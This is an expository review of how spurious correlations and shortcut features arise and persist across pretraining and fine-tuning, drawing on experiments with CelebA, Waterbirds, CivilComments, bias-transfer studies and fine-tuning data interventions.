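# Finding and removing spurious correlations that arise across several stages of model training

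## Shortcut features and training in stages

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in a model's training data but not in general. Machine-learning models pick up such links easily because training strengthens any cue that lowers the error, regardless of why it works. Developers usually train a model in stages, starting with a large general dataset, continuing on a smaller and more specialised one, and sometimes adding further rounds. A model can learn to rely on a misleading cue at any stage, and later training may not remove that reliance. Anyone who wants to remove it then has to decide which part of the training to change.

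### A network that detects blond hair

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond hair from dark. They started with a standard 50-layer image classifier, ResNet-50, that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled general photographs. They then trained it further on 162,770 pictures from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The network classified 94.8% of new pictures correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men.

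The make-up of the training data explains most of this. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such failures without labels for the misleading cue, reports that the training pictures include 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women are blond, against 2% of the men, so answering "not blond" for every man without looking at his hair would be right 98% of the time. Gender is a very good cue on this dataset, but it fails on blond men, the people the network gets wrong. The network classified 99.9% of even its worst training group correctly, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. It had fitted the blond men in the training data without learning to recognise new ones.

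Hair colour is the core feature here, the cue that does determine the label. Gender is the shortcut feature, the cue on which the network relies because of a spurious correlation. (The network has no direct access to gender, of course, only to the looks that go with CelebA's "male" tag.)

Researchers do not all define these terms alike. For Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the target in the training data but is irrelevant to the true labelling function. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, put it in causal terms: the pattern goes with the label statistically but has no genuine causal relation to it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a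 more exact condition. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and write y for the label. Then

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment,}$$

where ⊥ stands for statistical independence. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks. In deployment it carries none.

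Read strictly, this condition excludes the blond-hair case. If hair colour fully determines the label, gender adds no information once hair colour is known, even in the training data. The network still uses gender, presumably because it detects hair colour imperfectly and gender helps it classify unclear pictures. This mismatch fits the complaint in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. The looser working definition is enough for most experiments because their designers choose the cue in advance and know which feature the model should use.

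### Pretraining, fine-tuning and stages

Pretraining is the initial training on a large general dataset, here ImageNet. Fine-tuning is further training on data for a specific task, here CelebA. An image classifier like ResNet-50 has many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer that computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those features. Fine-tuning can change every layer, as it did in the blond-hair network, or only the last, with the others frozen.

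The choice between retraining the whole network and retraining only the last layer matters a good deal for shortcuts, because last-layer retraining leaves the existing features unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two procedures as "full-network" and "fixed-feature" transfer. *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses "fine-tuning" for either, so two papers that report results "after fine-tuning" may have used quite different procedures. Last-layer retraining can also be a third step, as when a developer pretrains on ImageNet, fine-tunes the whole network on faces, and then fits a new last layer.

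Training in stages is one long sequence of small updates to the weights, each computed from a batch of examples. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a stage as any set of these updates. A stage can be pretraining, a round of fine-tuning, or an arbitrary slice of a single run. In its tests for spurious correlations, the paper divides one training run into ten stages. How finely to divide a run depends on what the investigator wants to know. A stage includes training settings, such as the learning rate (which sets the size of each update), as well as data. Training on the same pictures at a tenth of the learning rate changes the weights much less, so the stage has less influence on the final model.

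### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To detect a shortcut, researchers divide the test data into groups. A group contains all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature. Two hair labels and two genders make four groups. Write A_g for a model's accuracy on group g, n_g for the number of test examples in that group and n for the total. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g .$$

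The average weights each group by its size, but the worst-group figure does not, so a group of 180 people can determine it as easily as a group of 10,000.

The example below uses the real sizes of CelebA's test groups. The average accuracy and the accuracy for blond men match the results of Sagawa and colleagues, but the accuracies for the other three groups are invented to be consistent with them.

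| Group | Test pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 9,767 | 9,376 | 96.0% |
| Men, not blond | 7,535 | 7,460 | 99.0% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 2,009 | 81.0% |
| Blond men | 180 | 74 | 41.1% |
| All | 19,962 | 18,919 | 94.8% |

Blond men make up 0.9% of the test set. The network's average accuracy would fall to 94.4% if it got all of them wrong and rise to 95.3% if it got all of them right, so a developer who looks only at the average could hardly tell the two cases apart.

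*Change is Hard* (2023), which compares methods across twelve datasets, observes that worst-group accuracy has become the standard measure in this field. The paper argues for reporting other measures too, such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the group is small. With 180 pictures of blond men, a single picture changes the result by more than half a percentage point, and chance in the choice of pictures alone gives a margin of error of about seven points either way.

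Baselines also differ. *ExMap* reports the same 41.1% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on CelebA, while Park and colleagues report 62.6%, with nearly the same average accuracy. Part of the difference probably comes from model selection, since Park and colleagues keep the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy. A method that reaches 80% has therefore gained about 40 points over one baseline or about 17 over the other, so comparisons between set-ups mean little.

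### CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments

Three benchmarks come up again and again in this research.

| Benchmark | Label | Shortcut feature | Training examples | Smallest training group | Smallest test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 180 (blond men) |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 642 (waterbirds, on either background) |
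| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 269,038 | 12,731 with four groups; 1,003 with eight separate identities | 520 (toxic, mentioning "other religions") |

CelebA's skew comes from the photographs themselves, and the test set has much the same skew as the training set.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which left 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. Because they built the images themselves, they could split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets to measure the rare groups more accurately. They concede that a real project would probably have a skewed validation set too, which would make its model harder to tune. A pretrained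 ResNet-50 with ordinary fine-tuning reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. That average weights the groups by their shares of the training data, where the two mismatched groups make up only 5%, so a plain average over the balanced test images would be lower.

CivilComments consists of comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment for toxicity, and a majority vote set the label. The version most researchers use comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data. It records which of eight identities the text of each comment mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), regardless of who wrote it. Combining the eight identities with the two labels gives sixteen groups. These groups overlap, because a comment can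 mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses a coarser version with four groups, which records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

The correlation varies a lot by identity. In the test set, about 32% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and got 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

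The shortcut does not explain the 56.0% worst-group accuracy well. The model did badly on *toxic* comments that mention other religions, which should be easy for a model that treats such a mention as a sign of toxicity. Much of the problem seems to be that toxic comments are rare, since giving the two labels equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. With a similar correction, the pattern expected from the shortcut does appear. The models correctly classified 92.6% of harmless comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people. This gap may also partly reflect how hard the comments are to judge, since annotators may disagree more about some identities than others. A low worst-group score is therefore not enough to show that a shortcut caused the model's errors.

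### Presence, origin and repair

Suppose the blond-hair network does use gender. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the shortcut is present in the final model, which stage introduced it, and which stage is the best place to remove it.

Whether a model contains a shortcut depends only on its finished weights. The usual evidence is accuracy on each group, but a more direct test is to change the cue and leave everything else alone. Salman and colleagues pasted a small yellow square onto pictures that a network had classified correctly and counted how often it then misclassified them. Gender is much harder to add to or remove from a picture, which is one reason planted cues are so common in this research.

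Finding a shortcut's origin means asking what the final model would do if the updates of one stage had never happened. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the effect of the stage. Both stages could have contributed to the blond-hair network's shortcut. The CelebA pictures contain the correlation, but pretraining may already have produced features from which gender is easy to read. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one network to classify gender and three others to classify hats, fringes and chubbiness, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA pictures for eleven different attributes. The gender network ended up more biased than the others on four attributes, including blond hair, and no more biased on the other seven. This shows that pretraining can contribute to the shortcut, but not that ImageNet pretraining did, since it doesn't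 train networks to classify gender.

The best stage at which to fix a spurious correlation may not be the stage that introduced it. In the yellow square experiment, the origin is known because Salman and colleagues added the square to dog pictures in ImageNet themselves. They then fine-tuned the network on new data in which the square appeared at random across all classes. Fine-tuning every layer removed the network's sensitivity to the square without repeating the pretraining, while fine-tuning only the last layer left some of that sensitivity in place.

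Removing the stage that caused a shortcut is not always sensible either. If the CelebA round alone caused the gender shortcut, skipping it would remove both the shortcut and the model's ability to detect blond hair. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their method as a diagnostic tool, not an automatic remedy.

The layers where a shortcut is found don't necessarily show which training stage introduced it, since one stage can change all the layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning spread throughout the network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature.

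Researchers hold four main views about where to look for spurious correlations and where to correct them, and they disagree partly because some are discussing origin and others repair. Salman and colleagues stress that biases can pass from pretraining into the final model even when the fine-tuning data is free of them, so carefully cleaning that data does not guarantee an unbiased model. Wang and Russakovsky agree that biases can carry over, but argue that the fine-tuning data is the better place to intervene because fairly small changes to it can correct them. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training often produces good core features but weights them badly, so retraining the last layer on data where the spurious correlation does not hold is enough. Zhang and colleagues would determine which stage is responsible case by case, by estimating each stage's effect from the record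 of that training run.

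## The view that shortcuts are carried over from pretraining

On this view, pretraining is the main source of shortcuts. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode them and changes only the weights that affect the model's errors on the new data. Salman and colleagues use the term "bias transfer" for when a bias of the pretrained model remains after fine-tuning on other data.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place

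The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Take labels y of +1 and −1, and half the squared error as the loss. One training step on an example x replaces the weights w with

$$w - \eta\,(w^\top x - y)\,x,$$

where η is the learning rate. The bracket is a single number, the model's error on that example, so the change in the weights is always a multiple of x. If an input is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes, however long training lasts.

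Suppose pretraining has produced a model with a weight of 0.5 on the core feature and 1.0 on the shortcut feature. The core input always equals the label. The shortcut input is +1 or −1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The table shows how the two weights change when the model is fine-tuned on a set where the cue never appears and, separately, on a set where it appears in every example with a random sign. The learning rate is 0.1, and each step is averaged over the whole set.

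| Steps | Core weight (both sets) | Shortcut weight, cue absent | Shortcut weight, cue random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When the cue is absent, the core weight rises to 1 and the training error falls to zero, so the developer sees a model that fits its data perfectly. The shortcut does harm only when the cue returns and disagrees with the label. After ten steps, such an example with label +1 scores 0.83 − 1.00 = −0.17, and the model misclassifies it. When the cue is random, relying on it causes errors during training, and each step removes a tenth of the shortcut's remaining weight. The same example then scores 0.83 − 0.35 = 0.48, and the model classifies it correctly. The cue also has to be reasonably common for the shortcut to shrink this quickly. If it appeared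 in only one example in ten, each step would remove a hundredth of the remaining weight, leaving 0.90 after ten steps.

Salman and colleagues argue more generally that when a model has more inputs than fine-tuning examples, the examples can't cover every direction in the input space, so the model keeps its pretrained weights in the directions they miss. Xue and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on data without the cue leaves the shortcut weight unchanged, and that mixing the cue into every class drives the weight to zero. Neither argument includes weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step and would slowly shrink even an unused weight.

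It is less clear how far the linear argument applies to real networks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) extends part of it to deep linear networks, which stack several layers with no non-linear steps between them. In these networks, the part of the first layer's weights that is perpendicular to the fine-tuning data stays fixed, but the later layers change and can amplify or dampen the first layer's output. In an ordinary image network, the weights that respond to a dog's collar also respond to many other things, so fine-tuning on pictures without collars can still change them. The linear argument therefore shows that a shortcut can survive fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in real networks.

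### The yellow square

Salman and colleagues conducted the founding study of this view. Their yellow-square experiment adapts the backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training pictures and relabels them, so that the trigger later forces a chosen answer. The experimenters added the square to a share of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes, for example 10%, and left the labels unchanged, so the square became a sign of "dog". They trained one ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on this altered ImageNet and another on the original. They then fine-tuned both on a range of other datasets that contained no squares.

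Their measure, the attack success rate, counts only pictures that the network had classified correctly without the square:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\,\big],$$

where C is the classifier and T adds the square. A square can hide something important in a picture, so even a network that has never seen one will make some of these errors. The evidence for bias transfer is the difference between the two networks.

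When only the last layer was retrained, the network pretrained on the altered ImageNet was consistently more sensitive to the square across the new datasets. The difference was smaller but still present when every layer was retrained. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but that sensitivity had no clear relation to the network's sensitivity after fine-tuning. This makes it hard to predict bias transfer by testing the pretrained model. It also means that a cue on a small share of the pretraining pictures can be enough to cause bias transfer.

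The result for full fine-tuning may depend on the network. Salman and colleagues repeated the test by fine-tuning other standard architectures on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures in ten classes), and all of them seemed more robust than ResNet-18 when every layer could change. The square's effect still carried over in all of them when the features were frozen.

Adding squares at random to the fine-tuning data removed the sensitivity to them only when every layer could change. The two-weight model predicts that success. The failure with frozen features suggests that those features mix the square with useful information, so a new last layer can't ignore the square without losing some of that information.

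### People, collars and gender

A network might handle an artificial cue like the yellow square differently from the cues in ordinary photographs, so Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They chose the pictures so that people appeared with every dog and with no cat. A comparison network was trained on pictures without people. They then fine-tuned on 485 new pictures of each animal, again without people, which is the absent-cue case of the linear model. The first network remained highly sensitive to people, whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network.

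Xue and colleagues found that the outcome can differ between cues within one network. They started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet, meaning it was trained on pictures altered to fool it. The network associated collars with Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, and flames with lighters. They fine-tuned all its layers on ImageNet pictures after filtering out those likely to contain the cue.

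| Test pictures | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ridgebacks with a collar | 70.2% | 66.8% |
| Ridgebacks without a collar | 27.4% | 23.5% |
| Lighters with a flame | 76.9% | 43.6% |
| Lighters without a flame | 13.9% | 26.4% |

The collar gap stayed at about 43 points, as the linear argument predicts, but the flame gap shrank from 63 points to 17, which it does not predict. Most of that change came from a 33-point fall in accuracy on lighters with flames, so the network partly lost the shortcut but improved much less at recognising lighters without flames. The automatic filter for flames may have missed some, which would also have given the network a chance to adjust.

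The experiment on gender and age poses the hardest problem for anyone who relies on balanced fine-tuning data. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 CelebA pictures, in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. They pretrained a comparison network on 10,000 pictures split equally among the four combinations of gender and age. They then fine-tuned both networks on 10,000 new faces, half old and half young, using three versions of this data with only women, 20% men, and 50% men. Gender did not predict age in any version.

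In every version, the network with the skewed pretraining was more sensitive to gender than the comparison network. This held with both frozen features and full fine-tuning, so Wang and Russakovsky's reply that frozen layers probably explain the persistence does not account for the result with full fine-tuning. The direction of the remaining gender gap changed with the share of men in the fine-tuning data, so that data affected the network's behaviour without removing the sensitivity inherited from pretraining.

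The two-weight model predicts that the shortcut should fade when both genders appear in balanced numbers. The shortcut did not fade, for at least two possible reasons. Fine-tuning lasted only about 200 steps (20 passes over the data in batches of 1,024), which may have been too few. Gender and age may also not behave like two separate inputs. A network that learned about age from mostly old men and young women may have built features that respond to both at once, and training on balanced data then has to separate gender from age. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Longer training would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

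### Cues already in ImageNet

In all these experiments except the one on collars and flames, the researchers had planted the shortcut or exaggerated it through their choice of pictures. Salman and colleagues used an ordinary ImageNet model for their last set of tests. They looked for patterns that are associated with one ImageNet class and easy to lay over any picture, such as a yellow circle for "tennis ball" and a chain-like mesh for "chain-link fence". Adding these patterns to ImageNet pictures shifted the model's answers towards the matching class.

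They then fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include neither tennis balls nor fences, and overlaid the same patterns on its test images. The model's predictions became heavily skewed towards particular classes, even when fine-tuning updated every layer. The patterns hardly affected a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, and its predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes. The mesh had similar effects after fine-tuning on images of birds, flowers, food and scenes.

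A model with ten new classes can't output "tennis ball", so the original link between cue and label is lost. The model still has a strong internal response to yellow circles, which the new last layer happens to connect with another class. This differs somewhat from a shortcut that points to the same label throughout. The comparison is also less clean than the one with the square, because pretraining on ImageNet changes far more than a network's response to tennis balls. A stricter test would compare two models pretrained on ImageNet, one with the tennis-ball class and one without it.

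The outcomes of the whole study by Salman and colleagues are as follows.

| Cue | Fine-tuning data | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Bias remains | Bias remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares at random in all classes | Some bias remains | Bias removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Gender as a sign of age | Women only, ages balanced | Bias remains | Bias remains |
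| Gender as a sign of age | Men and women, ages balanced | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Tennis ball, chain-link fence | CIFAR-10 | Bias remains | Bias remains |

The way a model is pretrained also seems to affect whether its biases survive fine-tuning. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit and Ray, 2023) compared a range of publicly available image models. Regardless of the fine-tuning dataset, models pretrained with labels on datasets such as ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were more likely to keep their biases than self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. Fine-tuning on larger datasets was also more likely to introduce new biased associations, so some biases that look inherited in a finished model could be new. For language models, checkpoints saved during training allow a similar comparison between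 stages.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) gives a medical example. Vision transformers divide a picture into small patches and use attention heads to decide which patches to draw information from. In one model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a single head concentrated on the text that hospitals stamp in the corner of chest X-rays. By the paper's measure, it favoured the corner over the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays for 15 passes, it still did so in 121 of those 123.

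Because ImageNet is not a collection of stamped X-rays, the model presumably kept a general detector of high-contrast detail from pretraining rather than a learned link between hospital codes and disease. It is unclear whether the head affects the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a separate X-ray classifier, the prediction changed in 4.9% of the affected pictures and 5.2% of the others. They attribute this to other heads carrying the same information, but the result would be the same if the head had little influence. They also suggest that the stamps remained predictive in the fine-tuning data, in which case nothing in fine-tuning would have discouraged the model from attending to them. They name fine-tuning on pictures without stamps as the decisive next experiment.

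### Shortcuts from both stages at once

A model can end up with both old and new shortcuts if fine-tuning adds new ones without removing the old. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets this out in two lemmas and a corollary. The first lemma is the familiar result that a model trained from scratch on data with a shortcut feature gives that feature a non-zero weight. The second is the persistence result from Xue and colleagues. If a model has one weight for a pretraining shortcut that is absent from the fine-tuning data, one for a useful feature and one for a shortcut in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning leaves the first weight unchanged and gives the third a non-zero value. Both shortcuts then affect the final model.

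Roh and colleagues give the example of a duck classifier. In pretraining, the model learned to attend to backgrounds, which help with many tasks but are misleading here because ducks and other animals live on both ponds and grass. Most of the ducks in the fine-tuning pictures are white, so the finished model may rely on both background and colour. The argument covers only shortcuts that do not overlap between the two stages. When the same cue is misleading in both, they treat the problem as an ordinary spurious correlation.

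They go on to argue that a fine-tuned model can do worse on new kinds of data than either the pretrained model or one trained from scratch, and they support this with an example that has five weights, for inputs x₁ to x₅. The first and last inputs are shortcuts and the middle three are useful:

| Model | Weights on x₁ to x₅ | Mean error on their four test points |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
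| Trained from scratch | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

Fine-tuning adds the missing useful feature x₄, but it also adds the shortcut x₅ and keeps the shortcut x₁. The doubled error depends on the choice of test points. In all four, the two shortcut inputs have the same sign, so their effects add up. When the signs are opposite, the effects cancel and the fine-tuned model makes no error. Averaged over both cases, its mean error is 1, the same as for the other two models, although its mean squared error is still higher (2 against about 1.1). The lemmas therefore establish that both shortcuts can be active together, but whether this makes the model worse than the other two depends on how the shortcut inputs combine in the data it is used on.

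The evidence from real tasks is also mixed. Roh and colleagues used T5, a pretrained language model, to predict customers' 1-to-5 ratings of films and products. The errors below are for data unlike the fine-tuning data.

| New data | All layers fine-tuned | Only last layer trained | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other film genres | 1.268 | 1.218 | 1.291 |
| Book ratings from a later year | 1.543 | 1.529 | 1.532 |
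| Products other than books | 2.029 | 1.759 | 1.494 |

The fine-tuned model was clearly the worst only on products other than books. On later book ratings, all three models performed about equally, and on other film genres, the fine-tuned model did better than the one trained from scratch. These comparisons also do not identify any particular shortcut, so the result could also arise because a language model is poorly suited to predicting ratings.

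The same doubt applies to the remedy Roh and colleagues propose. They combine the pretrained model's layers with a small network trained from scratch, hoping that neither will share the other's shortcuts. On later book ratings, this cut the error from 1.543 to 1.310, but the small network alone reached 1.326, so most of the gain there may come from using a model that suits the task.

### One shortcut weakened, another introduced

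Pretraining can weaken shortcuts as well as introduce them. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50 models trained on Waterbirds from random weights with ones pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds in every layer. Without deciding in advance which cues to look for, they searched for differences in how the two kinds of model use the same training pictures.

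It relies on datamodels, a form of data attribution, which means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. For one test picture x, the experimenters train many networks, each on a random half S′ of the training set, and record how strongly each network favours the right answer. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

$$f(x, S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_{x,i}\,,$$

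where f is the strength of the right answer and θ with the subscripts x and i estimates how much training picture i adds to it. Each test picture thus gets a list of numbers, one for every training picture. Shah and colleagues trained 50,000 networks for each of the two procedures to estimate these lists, though they report that a tenth as many gives similar ones.

The next step is to remove what the two procedures have in common, by scaling every list to the same length and then subtracting from a picture's list under one procedure the part that points in the same direction as its list under the other. Suppose there were only two training pictures, and a test picture had the list (0.6, 0.8) with pretraining and (1, 0) without. The remainder is (0, 0.8), which means the second training picture affects only the pretrained networks. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the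 main patterns in a large table of numbers, then picks out groups of training pictures that affect the networks under one procedure and not the other. The last step is to look at the test pictures that fit each pattern best and guess what they have in common.

Two groups of landbird pictures stood out, one with yellow birds and the other with human faces in the background. To test whether these features affected the networks' predictions, Shah and colleagues pasted yellow squares or faces onto test pictures and measured the change in the predicted probability of "landbird", averaged over 500 networks of each kind.

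| Added to the picture | Change without pretraining | Change with ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | +12 points | −4 points |
| Human face | −1 point (not significant) | +4 points |

ImageNet pretraining removed the networks' tendency to treat yellow as a sign of a landbird, but it introduced a smaller tendency to treat faces as a sign of one. Waterbirds was built to study a different shortcut, the image background.

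The face shortcut needed both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it was not simply inherited. The training pictures that most affected the pretrained networks' answers on the face group were Waterbirds pictures with people in the background. The link between faces and landbirds therefore appears to come from the fine-tuning data, while pretraining supplied features that detected faces well enough for the networks to use it. Networks trained from scratch on the same pictures did not learn the link.

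Skipping ImageNet pretraining would also be a poor way to remove the response to faces. The pretrained networks reached 89.1% average accuracy and 63.9% on the worst group, compared with 63.6% and 5.7% for those trained from scratch. Training from scratch would prevent the four-point response to faces, but the classifier would be much less accurate and would have a twelve-point response to yellow.

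## The view that fine-tuning data decides

Researchers who hold this view accept that fine-tuned models can inherit shortcuts. They argue that the fine-tuning data usually influences the finished model more than the pretraining data does, and that a developer can change it far more easily. Wang and Russakovsky add that the harm a bias does depends on the application, so people preparing data for a particular task are better placed to notice it than people assembling a general dataset.

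Fine-tuning data can also create biases of its own. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. A dataset for one task has incidental properties that come from how it was collected, and fine-tuning can't separate them from what teaches the task. The finished model may then reproduce those properties on inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

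### When a network inherits a gender bias

Wang and Russakovsky compared a network pretrained on gender with three others. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men, where the false positive rate is the share of people without an attribute whom the network wrongly labels as having it. For example, if a network wrongly labels 10% of women without eyebags and 30% of men without eyebags as having them, the difference is −0.20. The gender network ended up more biased than the others on four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags.

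Wang and Russakovsky then looked for what distinguishes these four from the other seven. One factor is the correlation level, the share of women among the people who have the attribute:

$$\text{correlation level} = \frac{N(\text{women with the attribute})}{N(\text{women with the attribute}) + N(\text{men with the attribute})}.$$

In a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, gender does not help predict an attribute with a level of 50%, but it becomes more useful as the level moves towards 0% or 100%.

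Another factor is salience, or how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on pictures in which gender and the attribute always occurred together, so that it could use either one. They then tested it on pictures with all four combinations of the two to see which it had learned better. Eyeglasses are very salient, for example, while a slightly open mouth is not.

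In a regression on 22 observations, with each attribute included once at its natural correlation level and once at 80%, inherited bias was greater when the correlation was stronger (a coefficient of 2.19, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 3.85) and when gender was more salient than the attribute (1.30, from 0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide, so the direction of these effects is much better established than their size. The direction makes sense, since a network is more likely to keep using gender when gender predicts the label well and the attribute is hard to detect.

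The number of fine-tuning pictures also matters. With about 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags, the gender network ended up no more biased than the comparison network. Both still had some bias, but it no longer depended on which pretrained network Wang and Russakovsky had started from. Networks trained from scratch were less biased on small datasets, but also less accurate until they were trained on all 130,000 or so pictures.

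But more data does not always help. Wang and Russakovsky selected the half of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, in which objects best predicted gender. A network pretrained on gender and one pretrained to recognise outdoor parks differed more in bias after fine-tuning on 10,000 of these pictures than after fine-tuning on 1,000. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that using gender kept improving predictions on such skewed data.

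### Changing the mix of pictures

Wang and Russakovsky varied the correlation level of the fine-tuning data to see whether a developer could reduce the bias without changing the pretrained model. They kept the test data at a correlation level of 20%, meaning that women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The table gives their results for MoCo, a network pretrained on images without labels. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random picture with eyebags higher than a random picture without them.

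| Correlation level in fine-tuning data | AUC, different pictures | Bias, different pictures | AUC, reweighted pictures | Bias, reweighted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

If 200 of the 1,024 fine-tuning pictures show eyebags, raising the share of women among those 200 from 20% to 30% means replacing 20 pictures of men with pictures of women. This small increase cut the bias by about two-fifths with no visible loss in AUC. Reweighting, which gives some of the existing pictures more influence on training, helped less but required no new pictures. With only 128 fine-tuning pictures, larger changes to the mix were necessary.

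The eyebags experiment is better evidence for this practical advice than for the claim that fine-tuning overwrites pretrained bias. Its starting networks did not include the one pretrained on gender, and the original fine-tuning data was heavily skewed. Much of the improvement may therefore come from removing a bias that the fine-tuning data would have introduced.

In a more direct comparison by Wang and Russakovsky, a small change to the fine-tuning data helped more than a different pretraining dataset did, although they studied underrepresentation, not a spurious correlation. They fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a dataset with homes from a wider range of countries and incomes than COCO. The network pretrained on ImageNet then had the correct answer among its top five guesses for 8.4% of new Dollar Street objects, compared with 13.1%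 for one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse dataset. Raising the Dollar Street share of the fine-tuning data to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%.

### Biographies and Wikipedia comments

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied the same question in language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on two tasks. One task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography. The dataset contains over 400,000 biographies. Their pronouns were removed, but words such as "mother" still reveal many people's gender. For each occupation, the researchers measured bias by dividing the share of "she" biographies that the model classified correctly by the same share for "he" biographies.

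The other task was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The false positive rate here is the share of harmless comments that the model wrongly flags as toxic. To measure bias against an identity term such as "gay" or "Muslim", Steed and colleagues divide the rate for comments that mention the term by the rate for all comments. If the model flags 12% of the harmless comments with the term and 4% of harmless comments overall, the ratio is 3. (The formula printed in the paper instead counts toxic comments that the model lets through. This contradicts the definition in the text and is probably a slip.)

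They also measured bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse", correcting for each pronoun's probability when the occupation was hidden. For identities, they had the model complete sentences about people from each group and scored how negative its 20 most likely words were.

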